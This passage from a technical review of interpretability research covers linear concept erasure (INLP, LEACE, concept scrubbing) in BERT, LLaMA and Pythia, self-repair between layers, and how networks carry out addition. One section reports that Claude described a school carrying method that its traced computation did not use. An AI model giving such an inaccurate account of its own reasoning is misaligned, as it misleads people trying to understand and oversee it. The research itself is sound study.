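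Language models are not usually tested on predicting a word that is already visible, so Elazar and colleagues repeated their experiment with the word hidden behind a mask token. BERT then got 57% of words right. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered this to 33%, while random erasure lowered it only to 55%. With part of speech erased, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences the predictions "and", "of" and "a" changed to "rotate", "say" and "final".

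### Recovery in later layers

When a variable is erased after the last layer, the network has no further layers in which to derive it again. Elazar and colleagues therefore also erased coarse part of speech at earlier layers, ran the remaining layers, and trained a new linear probe at each one.

With the words visible, BERT recovered most of the part-of-speech information when the erasure came early. The later probes scored 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their normal accuracy after erasure at any of the first seven layers, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points after erasure at higher layers. No one had retrained BERT, so in the early cases its existing weights had made part of speech detectable by a linear probe again.

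The model most likely recovers the tag from the identity of the word. The edited vector for "the" still differs from the edited vector for "dog", and "the" is almost always a determiner. A layer that already turns word identities into grammatical information can rebuild the tag from that difference. Attention could also pass on information about the sentence from the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, which Elazar and colleagues did not edit.

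When the word was masked, the pattern reversed. After erasure at the second layer, the later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues did not explain this difference. Perhaps the network has no word at a masked position from which to look up a tag, so it has to infer the tag from the surrounding words, and early erasure disrupts that inference.

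Because a model can rebuild a variable after it is erased, it is hard to tell where the model uses that variable by erasing it at a single layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT at one layer at a time, again with the words visible. Word prediction changed only mildly until layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. They concluded that part of speech has most of its causal effect at layer 11. But a model that used part of speech throughout, and rebuilt it after each early erasure, could produce the same results, because almost no layers remain after layer 11 to rebuild it. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that unchanged performance after an erasure does not show that the model ignores the property, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

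Two other experiments suggest that such copies and pathways are common. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that language models store syntactic information redundantly. An ordinary probe can rely on only one copy, so an edit based on it may have little effect. The researchers put a dropout layer in front of the probe. This layer randomly hides parts of the activation during training, which encourages the probe to use several copies. Edits based on these probes showed that question-answering models use syntax, which edits based on standard probes had not shown.

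*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) traced grammatical number (singular or plural) through BERT. The information moves from the noun to the verb at particular layers, passing through other tokens, and BERT encodes it in orthogonal directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing number changed which verb form BERT predicted. But an eraser fitted only to nouns and applied after the information has moved would leave the number encoded at the verb intact.

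Erasing a variable can lower a model's accuracy at one layer and raise it at another. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation at BERT's sixth layer lowered accuracy on an inference test involving negation from 59% to 45.7%. At some other layers, the same kind of erasure raised accuracy, apparently because it removed misleading similarities between sentences.

### The BERT experiments with a smaller edit

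INLP removed so many directions that it is difficult to attribute the damage in the original experiments to the erased property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of them, erasing each property after the last layer as before. With the words visible and an original accuracy of 94.1%, they obtained these results:

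| Property erased | INLP (directions removed) | Random control for INLP | LEACE (directions removed) | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (779) | 4.7% | 86.8% (41) | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (765) | 4.9% | 71.0% (45) | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (240) | 90.2% | 90.2% (12) | 94.0% |

Erasing dependency labels lowered the model's accuracy by more than 85 percentage points with INLP and by about 7 with LEACE. INLP had destroyed most of the representation, reducing the rank of the activation matrix (its number of independent dimensions) by 629 out of 739, compared with 31 for LEACE. In the rerun, INLP also failed the first control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. It had passed this control for both properties in the original experiment.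 Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation in how many rounds INLP needs.

LEACE passed the same control in all three cases, so the properties matter for word prediction at this point in the network, but much less than the original figures suggested. After LEACE erased coarse part of speech, BERT still produced the right word nine times in ten. When the words were masked, erasure reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 50.4% for coarse part of speech, 48.2% for dependency labels and 37.6% for fine part of speech.

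These results come from a position followed only by a linear map, so no later layers can compensate for the erasure. Word prediction still works there because equalising the class means removes the average difference between classes such as nouns and verbs, but leaves many of the differences between individual nouns. An output layer can often use those differences to tell "dog" from "house".

The same reasoning may explain why the damage falls so heavily on determiners and conjunctions. Suppose "and" were the only conjunction. The mean vector for conjunctions would then be the mean vector for "and", and erasing part of speech would move it to the overall average. The output layer would, on average, give "and" no higher a score where it belongs than anywhere else. For a very small class, then, erasing the tag comes close to erasing the answer itself. In the rerun, LEACE lowered accuracy by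 68 points for determiners and 60 for conjunctions, but not at all for verbs, and it slightly raised accuracy for nouns. (Some of these classes seem to have contained very few test words, since accuracy for pronouns fell from exactly 100% to exactly 50%.)

### How much do the gold labels restore?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated the second control. When they supplied the gold labels, accuracy after LEACE rose to 96.6–96.8% for all three properties, slightly above the original 94.1%. With INLP, it rose to only 87.1% for dependency labels. The recovery after LEACE is good evidence that LEACE left most of the other information about the word in place.

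The control's result is weaker evidence that BERT's original procedure for predicting words survived. The original output layer has no inputs for the extra 32 numbers, so the control requires a wider layer and further training. That training can create a way of combining the labels with the erased vectors that BERT never used. Accuracy above the original level also suggests that the labels give the new layer extra information that helps it predict words. Elazar and colleagues saw the same effect when they attached gold labels to vectors they had not erased, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

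The size of the rerun's improvement is also misleading. To add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to rebuild the output stage. Without the labels, the rebuilt version got at most 1.2% of words right on vectors erased with LEACE, while the original output layer had got 71% to 90% right on vectors erased the same way. Most of the apparent gain of more than 95 points therefore comes from repairing the output stage. A control with frozen weights would have to restore the missing information in the form that the original layer uses.

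Some interventions overwrite a variable instead of deleting it. For example, a researcher can change the activations in "the boy with the keys" so that the subject is encoded as plural, and check whether BERT now gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks". If it does, the existing weights must respond to the edited information. A deletion is harder to interpret, since accuracy may drop because of general damage, or stay the same because the model recovers from the deletion.

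Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two kinds of edit on this agreement task. They trained separate probes to measure completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable at every layer. The two deletion methods, INLP and RLACE, were far less reliable than the methods that overwrote the property. They did not test LEACE.

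### Erasing a variable at every layer

If later layers can recover a variable after a single erasure, the natural response is to erase it at every layer. INLP is impractical for this because removing hundreds of directions at each layer would reduce the model's output to gibberish. LEACE removes few enough directions to make this possible.

Belrose and colleagues erase a variable at every layer of a language model with a method called concept scrubbing. The method fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed, so each eraser also removes any linearly readable information about the variable that the previous layer has rebuilt.

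They used this procedure to remove part of speech from seven language models in two families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. These models predict each token from the ones before it. For each family, they fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and tested on four million others. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

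| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
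| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an earlier linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores the context and uses only each token's frequency.

Scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the loss of every model, while removing equally many random directions had almost no effect. This is the strongest evidence against the view that linear erasure leaves a model's skills largely intact. If the frozen layers could easily have rebuilt and used part of speech in some nonlinear form, the loss should have risen much less. Belrose and colleagues concluded that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

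It is less clear how much of the damage comes from losing part-of-speech information. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information would still have information about word frequencies and a good deal about the topic of the text, so it should beat a predictor without any context. A loss of 3.57 bits means that Pythia 6.9B was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens, which suggests that its later layers were receiving activations they could not process properly.

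The LLaMA models did better. LLaMA 7B kept a little over half of its original advantage over token frequencies, and LLaMA 30B kept about 40%. Much of their ability to use context therefore survived, but none of them worked normally.

The comparison with SAL is also evidence against attributing the whole increase in loss to the removal of part of speech. Both erasers aim to remove the same linearly readable information, but LLaMA 7B's loss was 1.5 bits higher with SAL than with LEACE, so the extra damage must come from something else. Belrose and colleagues note that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. LEACE does less damage, but the experiment doesn't separate its unwanted effects from the intended one.

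Erasing a variable can have unwanted effects when other features share its direction. *Hidden not Deleted* describes small networks in which two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis. Applying LEACE to B reduced detection of B to chance, as intended, but also raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Part of speech is correlated with word frequency, word identity and many other properties, so erasing it with LEACE probably removes some of their signal too. These small errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

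Random erasure does little to control for this, because a language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a few random directions will usually carry only a small share of the signal. The directions that separate parts of speech may carry a large share. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* used energy-matched random erasure, which removed a comparable amount of signal. Scrubbing an unrelated variable that varies just as strongly would be another useful control.

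### Scrubbing narrower variables

Belrose and colleagues wrote that concept scrubbing still needed tests on much narrower variables than part of speech, with measures of behaviour. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran experiments of this kind on small transformers trained from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. Phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects in the training sentences, but modified indirect objects in the test sentences, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

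The full models solved only about half of the test sentences. By pruning weights, Kumon and Yanaka found a subnetwork inside each model that solved more than 90%. They then removed different kinds of syntactic information from these subnetworks. Removing all information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy to almost zero on both tasks. Removing all dependency labels reduced it to almost zero for the formulas, but not for the translations.

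The damage seems more selective than in the Pythia models. After losing phrase boundaries, the translation subnetwork could no longer translate the sentences, but the encoder's output still contained information about the individual words. A linear classifier trained on that output translated all the content words correctly in 83.8% of sentences, compared with 87.9% before. This is good evidence that scrubbing can stop a trained network from carrying out a skill. However, the classifier's results don't show whether the original decoder still works for other purposes, and a sentence with a single wrong word counted as a complete failure.

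Scrubbing only the boundaries of phrases that modified indirect objects did much less damage. The subnetworks still solved many of the test sentences, even though those sentences depend on this structure. This could mean, as Kumon and Yanaka infer, that the subnetworks also had a second solution that did not follow the rules of syntax, or it could mean that they rebuilt the missing boundaries from the remaining syntactic information. A linear probe could almost never read the labels after scrubbing, and Kumon and Yanaka took this as evidence that nonlinear encoding was negligible. But LEACE is designed to make linear probes fail, so the probe's failure cannot rule out a nonlinear encoding.

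### Using a variable within one block

Concept scrubbing guards the input of every transformer block, which consists of attention and an MLP, but not the calculations inside the block. Because an MLP has a hidden layer, it can derive Z from a guarded input, use Z, and output only the result. The next eraser may then have nothing to remove.

To see how, take the variable stored in a magnitude from the previous section: x is 0 when Z = 0, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when Z = 1. Add a second coordinate c, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of x. The block's task is to pass c on if Z = 1 and to output 0 otherwise. Four ReLU units are enough:

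h₁ = ReLU(x + c − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x + c − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x − c − 1)

h₄ = ReLU(−x − c − 1)

The block writes the result R = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ to a new coordinate of the residual stream.

| Z | x | c | Active unit | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | h₁ | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | h₂ | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | h₃ | 1 | −1 |
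| 1 | −1 | −1 | h₄ | 1 | −1 |

The block's four hidden units add up to Z, so a linear probe on them would recover Z perfectly. But x and c at the block's input both average zero for either value of Z, and so does R at its output. LEACE therefore leaves the activations unchanged in both places, and concept scrubbing has no effect on the computation, even though it depends on Z for every input.

This works because R depends on Z only in combination with c. If the block instead wrote a value that was higher on average when Z = 1, the next eraser would remove that average difference. No eraser follows the last block, so that block could derive whether a subject is plural and directly raise the score of "walk" over "walks".

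The variable may also bypass the erasers because of where they were placed. In LLaMA and Pythia, a block's operations read a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their results to the stream itself. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE immediately after the normalisation. Going by that description, each eraser edits only the copy, so the stream can still carry the variable past the block to the output layer.

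The example shows that guarding every block's input cannot, in general, prevent a network from using a variable. It does not show that trained language models process part of speech this way, and their large losses under scrubbing suggest they mostly depend on a linearly readable form. Belrose and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained with the erasers in place would learn to get around them by encoding the variable in a completely nonlinear way.

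## How does a network carry out a skill over several layers?

Nobody designs the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have to work it out from the weights and activations. They have made the most progress with arithmetic, where they know every correct answer and can often test every possible input.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one attention layer and one MLP with 512 hidden units. Its input is two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorised those first, but after about 10,000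 passes through the data its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had learned a general skill.

The network first maps every number to a position on each of several circles. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, so adding numbers modulo 113 is the same as adding their angles. For example, with k = 14, the number 100 lies 1,400/113 turns from the start, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 20 lies 2 full turns and 54/113 of another from the start. The remainders add up to 98/113 of a turn. This is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98, and 7 is 100 + 20 modulo 113.

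The activations store each position as a cosine and a sine, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. To add two angles in this form, the network needs products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

No linear map can multiply two activations together. The attention layer and the MLP do it approximately, and the output weights then compute, for each candidate answer c,

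cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network does this at five frequencies and adds the results. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5. The closest competitor is the answer 16 too high or too low:

| Frequency k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
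|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | about 2.6 |

In exact arithmetic a single frequency would be enough, because 113 is prime, so no two numbers share a position on any of the circles. But the correct answer would then score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The other frequencies make the gap large enough to withstand small errors.

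Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. The output weights read almost exclusively from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the already tiny loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Removing any one frequency from the output also raised the loss significantly, so in practice the frequencies are only partly redundant.

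Removing the ten directions is a linear edit, and it does stop the skill. But Nanda and colleagues could choose those directions only because they had already worked out the procedure. The directions also encode the finished sum, just before a linear output.

### Which label would an eraser guard?

None of the network's ten sines and cosines corresponds to whether a is odd, though someone who had not reverse-engineered the network would probably start with a familiar property of the inputs like that one.

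Suppose the vector for a consists of only those ten coordinates, and the rest of the network computes the scores exactly as above, with all frequencies weighted equally. If all 113 values of a are equally likely, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, so LEACE reduces to an orthogonal projection. To guard the odd/even label, it removes one direction, which lies mostly along the sine at frequency 52, and leaves the other nine dimensions unchanged.

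With its weights unchanged, this idealised network still gives the correct answer for 111 of the 113 values of a, whatever b is. It fails only for a = 20 and a = 92, where an answer 16 away scores slightly higher than the correct one. Guarding a different yes/no label would remove a different direction, but still only one. Even if that direction coincided with one of the ten coordinates, no score would change by more than 1. The correct answer would still score at least 4, and every other answer would score less than 3.6.

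The odd/even label was hardly readable to begin with. A linear predictor fitted to the ten coordinates explains only about 1.3% of its variance, although the position on any one circle determines a and therefore whether a is odd. (Guarding the full value of a, with a separate label for each of the 113 numbers, would be a much more drastic edit. It would make all 113 vectors identical.)

Researchers can also miss a network's variables because they look for them in the wrong form. For modular multiplication, earlier analyses found that networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that only a few frequencies remain if we relabel each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵. We can multiply them by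 adding the exponents to get 9, subtracting 6 because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, and computing 3³, which is 6 modulo 7, the same as 4 × 5 = 20. The network turns multiplication into addition on a circle, but a researcher who labelled the numbers in their ordinary order would not see the circle.

Circular representations also appear outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features, combined through the same trigonometric identities, in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures. However, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit, and some networks use many more frequencies than others. The variables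 found in one network may therefore be absent from another with the same skill.

### Addition in language models

A network trained only on modular addition may have an unusually tidy procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a similar procedure in three general language models (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025). They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

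In these models, the activation for a number is approximately a combination of a linear term, proportional to the number, and the number's positions on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. The numbers 7, 17 and 47 share a position on the circle with period 10, so this circle encodes the units digit. The linear term and the circle with period 100 encode the number's rough size.

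To test whether the models use the helix, researchers ran a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with one for a different number, a, and measured how much the score for the answer a + b increased. In GPT-J, inserting the whole activation for a raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the part described by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial in a. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a that the model needs for the addition.

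The linear part of the helix would not be precise enough for addition by itself. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. So a linear probe could estimate a number's size accurately and still miss the information needed for exact addition.

The helix also shows how guarding a label can leave a redundant copy of the same information. The circle with period 2 encodes whether a is odd, since even numbers lie at one point and odd numbers at the opposite point. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely and the activations follow the helix exactly, guarding the odd/even label removes this coordinate and leaves the other three circles unchanged. But the circle with period 10 still determines the units digit of a, and therefore whether a is odd. A linear probe cannot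 use this copy, because even and odd digits alternate around the circle, so the average position of each group is the centre.

### Where the numbers go

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the procedure in most detail in GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
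3. At the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

As with grammatical number in BERT, an eraser therefore has to act at the right token and layer. Erasing *a* at the last token before layer 9 would remove little. Erasing it at its own token after layer 14 would mostly be too late, because the last token already has a copy. Erasing *a* at the last token after the model has formed the sum would not remove the answer.

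Removing the helix directions from the activations at a's token damaged addition about as much as removing the entire activation, so GPT-J needs the information in the helix to add. But the edit does not change the weights that move and combine the helices. In the replacement experiment, those weights produced a different sum when they received a different number. If a usable form of the number reaches them again, GPT-J can add as before.

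Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for a + b explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two models. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the useful information than the nine directions with the most variation.

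### One algorithm or many rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* after studying four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm.

Each rule belongs to a single neuron, a hidden unit in an MLP. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it raises the scores of 158 and about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number or a result with a certain remainder. No single rule identifies the answer, but many of them raise the score of 158 at once.

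About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved about two thirds of these problems, partly because other rules supported the same answers and partly because the neurons of a type did not always respond to problems that fitted their rule.

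Accuracy fell much further when the researchers instead chose which neurons to switch off for each problem, disabling several relevant types together. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules are redundant enough for the skill to withstand the loss of one type, but not the loss of all the types that a problem uses.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but it could also be responding to one region of the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's most important neurons do vary periodically with a, b and a + b. The two accounts still disagree about how the parts fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that one group of layers builds a representation of the sum and a later group reads it. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part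 of a larger mechanism, in which many unrelated rules each contribute a little to the answer.

The choice of model may explain some of the difference. The evidence for the trigonometric account comes mainly from GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues focus on Llama3-8B, although they report similar results for their other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. All these models represent numbers such as 158 as a single token, so a model that receives one digit at a time must do at least some of the work differently.

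### Parallel routes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for its MLPs. The substitute's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable patterns. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then changed those features in the original model to check the result.

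*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel routes that a language model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Neither route needs a carry. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which includes carrying the 1. A researcher who relied on this explanation might guard the carry, which does not appear in the procedure that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The trace is incomplete, so the model may still use a carry somewhere, but its explanation does not establish that it does.

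GPT-J's addition errors are another reason to be careful with this label. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were not significantly more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as they should be if the model were failing to carry. They think the errors arise when the model turns the helix for the sum into scores for possible answers, since answers 10 apart share a position on the circle with period 10.

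Claude also uses parts of its addition procedure in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can work out the volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An eraser fitted only on written sums might not cover such cases.

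Parallel routes also appear in factual recall. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". The model first activates features for Texas, then combines them with features for capitals. It also associates Dallas with Austin more directly, bypassing Texas. Guarding the name of the state could block the first route and leave the second intact.

In this example, though, the route through Texas strongly influenced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento" despite the shortcut, so a second route does not guarantee that the model will keep its original answer. The model used the same weights to find the capital of a state that the prompt had not mentioned.

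These examples come from the cases where the method worked best. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that parallel routes exist in a large language model, but not how common they are.

### How much do later layers compensate?

If a model has several routes to an answer, later layers may partly make up for damage to one of them. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. They usually study it by disabling a component, such as an attention head or a whole layer, rather than by erasing a labelled variable.

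Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when the output of a single attention head is replaced. A head can raise the score of the correct next token directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by influencing later components. If a head's direct contribution is 0.5 and nothing compensates, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text should lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

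"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, then extended the test to other models. When many of the heads were disabled, especially those in later layers, the rest of the network partly compensated, which is called self-repair. The repair was rarely complete, and disabling one of these heads still caused a small but noticeable loss on average. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token, from almost none to enough that the score ended up higher than before the head was disabled.

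Some of the compensation requires no backup procedure. Before the output layer, a language model normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of its size. Disabling a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and loses a direct contribution of 0.5, while normalisation enlarges everything by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Normalisation would not bring back an erased variable, because it only amplifies what is left.

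They traced another part of the effect to a small set of MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally cancel some of what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is disabled.

A toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows why it is hard to tell a backup from a cancellation. An early component writes a number x, normally 5, and a later component adds something to it. In the first version, the later component always adds −x, so the total is 0 whether x is 5 or has been set to 0. In the second version, the later component adds nothing when x is 5 and adds 5 when x has been set to 0, so the total is 5 in both cases. Disabling the early component leaves the output unchanged in both versions, but only the second has a backup.

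Cancellation appears to be common even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

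Patrawala and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair because it happens when nobody has disabled anything. But they found that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. An edit that removes part of a layer's contribution could therefore also reduce the correction that follows. The edit would then have a smaller final effect than its size suggests, even if no later layer had rebuilt the erased variable.

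## When does erasing one variable stop the computation that uses it?

Erasing a variable can stop a network from performing a skill, as erasing phrase boundaries did in Kumon and Yanaka's small translation models. Whether it does depends on how the network stores the variable and how its later weights use it. The carry in addition is simple enough that we can work out both in full.

### The carry, with one number per digit

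Let a and b be the units digits of two numbers, with all 100 pairs equally likely. Let Z be 1 if the sum needs a carry (a + b is 10 or more) and 0 otherwise. For each a, exactly a values of b produce a carry (none when a is 0, only 9 when a is 1, and so on). So 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 pairs need a carry, and always guessing "no carry" is right 55% of the time.

Suppose the activation is simply (a, b). A linear probe can then read the carry perfectly by checking whether a + b exceeds 9.5. To guard the carry, LEACE needs the covariance of each coordinate with Z:

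E[aZ] = (0×0 + 1×1 + … + 9×9) / 100 = 2.85

Cov(a, Z) = 2.85 − 4.5 × 0.45 = 0.825

The covariance for b is the same, so c = (0.825, 0.825). The two digits are independent and have equal variance, which reduces LEACE to an orthogonal projection. It removes the direction (1, 1), along which the sum varies:

r(a, b) = (4.5 + (a − b)/2, 4.5 − (a − b)/2)

Only the difference between the digits remains. For 47 + 38, the units digits (7, 8) move to (4, 5), and so does every other pair in which the second digit is one more than the first, such as (1, 2). Of these nine pairs, four have a carry and five don't.

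The same thing happens for every difference. Each pair (a, b) has a partner, (9 − b, 9 − a), with the same difference and a sum of 18 − (a + b). If one of the two has a carry, the other does not, so at least half the pairs with any given difference have no carry. "No carry" is therefore always the best guess, and no later layer of any size can exceed 55% accuracy. About 0.02 of the original 0.99 bits of information about the carry remain, because carries are a little rarer when the difference is odd, but this is too little to change the best guess.

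In this case, linear guarding does make the carry unusable, but it also does a lot of other damage. The network can no longer distinguish (1, 2), which sums to 3, from (7, 8), which sums to 15, so it has lost the last digit of the answer along with the carry.

### The carry, with twenty on/off units

Now suppose the network represents each digit with ten units, one for each value from 0 to 9. For a = 7, the unit u₇ is 1 and the other nine are 0. Units v₀ to v₉ represent b in the same way. The covariance of each unit with the carry is

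Cov(uᵢ, Z) = P(a = i and Z = 1) − P(a = i) × P(Z = 1) = i/100 − 0.045 = (i − 4.5)/100

and the same holds for vᵢ. The covariance vector therefore points along

w = (−4.5, −3.5, …, 4.5, −4.5, −3.5, …, 4.5)

LEACE again reduces to an orthogonal projection, this time along w:

r(x) = x − ((a + b − 9)/165) w

Here 165 is w·w. As before, the edit removes the one direction that encodes the sum linearly, and a probe trained with a convex loss now does no better than predicting the base rate. But these activations vary in 18 dimensions, and both digits can still be identified from the other 17. No unit changes by more than 9 × 4.5/165, or about 0.25, so units that were on stay at 0.75 or above, units that were off stay at 0.25 or below, and all 100 pairs remain distinct.

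One hidden layer is enough to compute the carry from them. Give the layer a ReLU unit for each of the 45 pairs (i, j) that produce a carry,

ReLU(uᵢ + vⱼ − 1)

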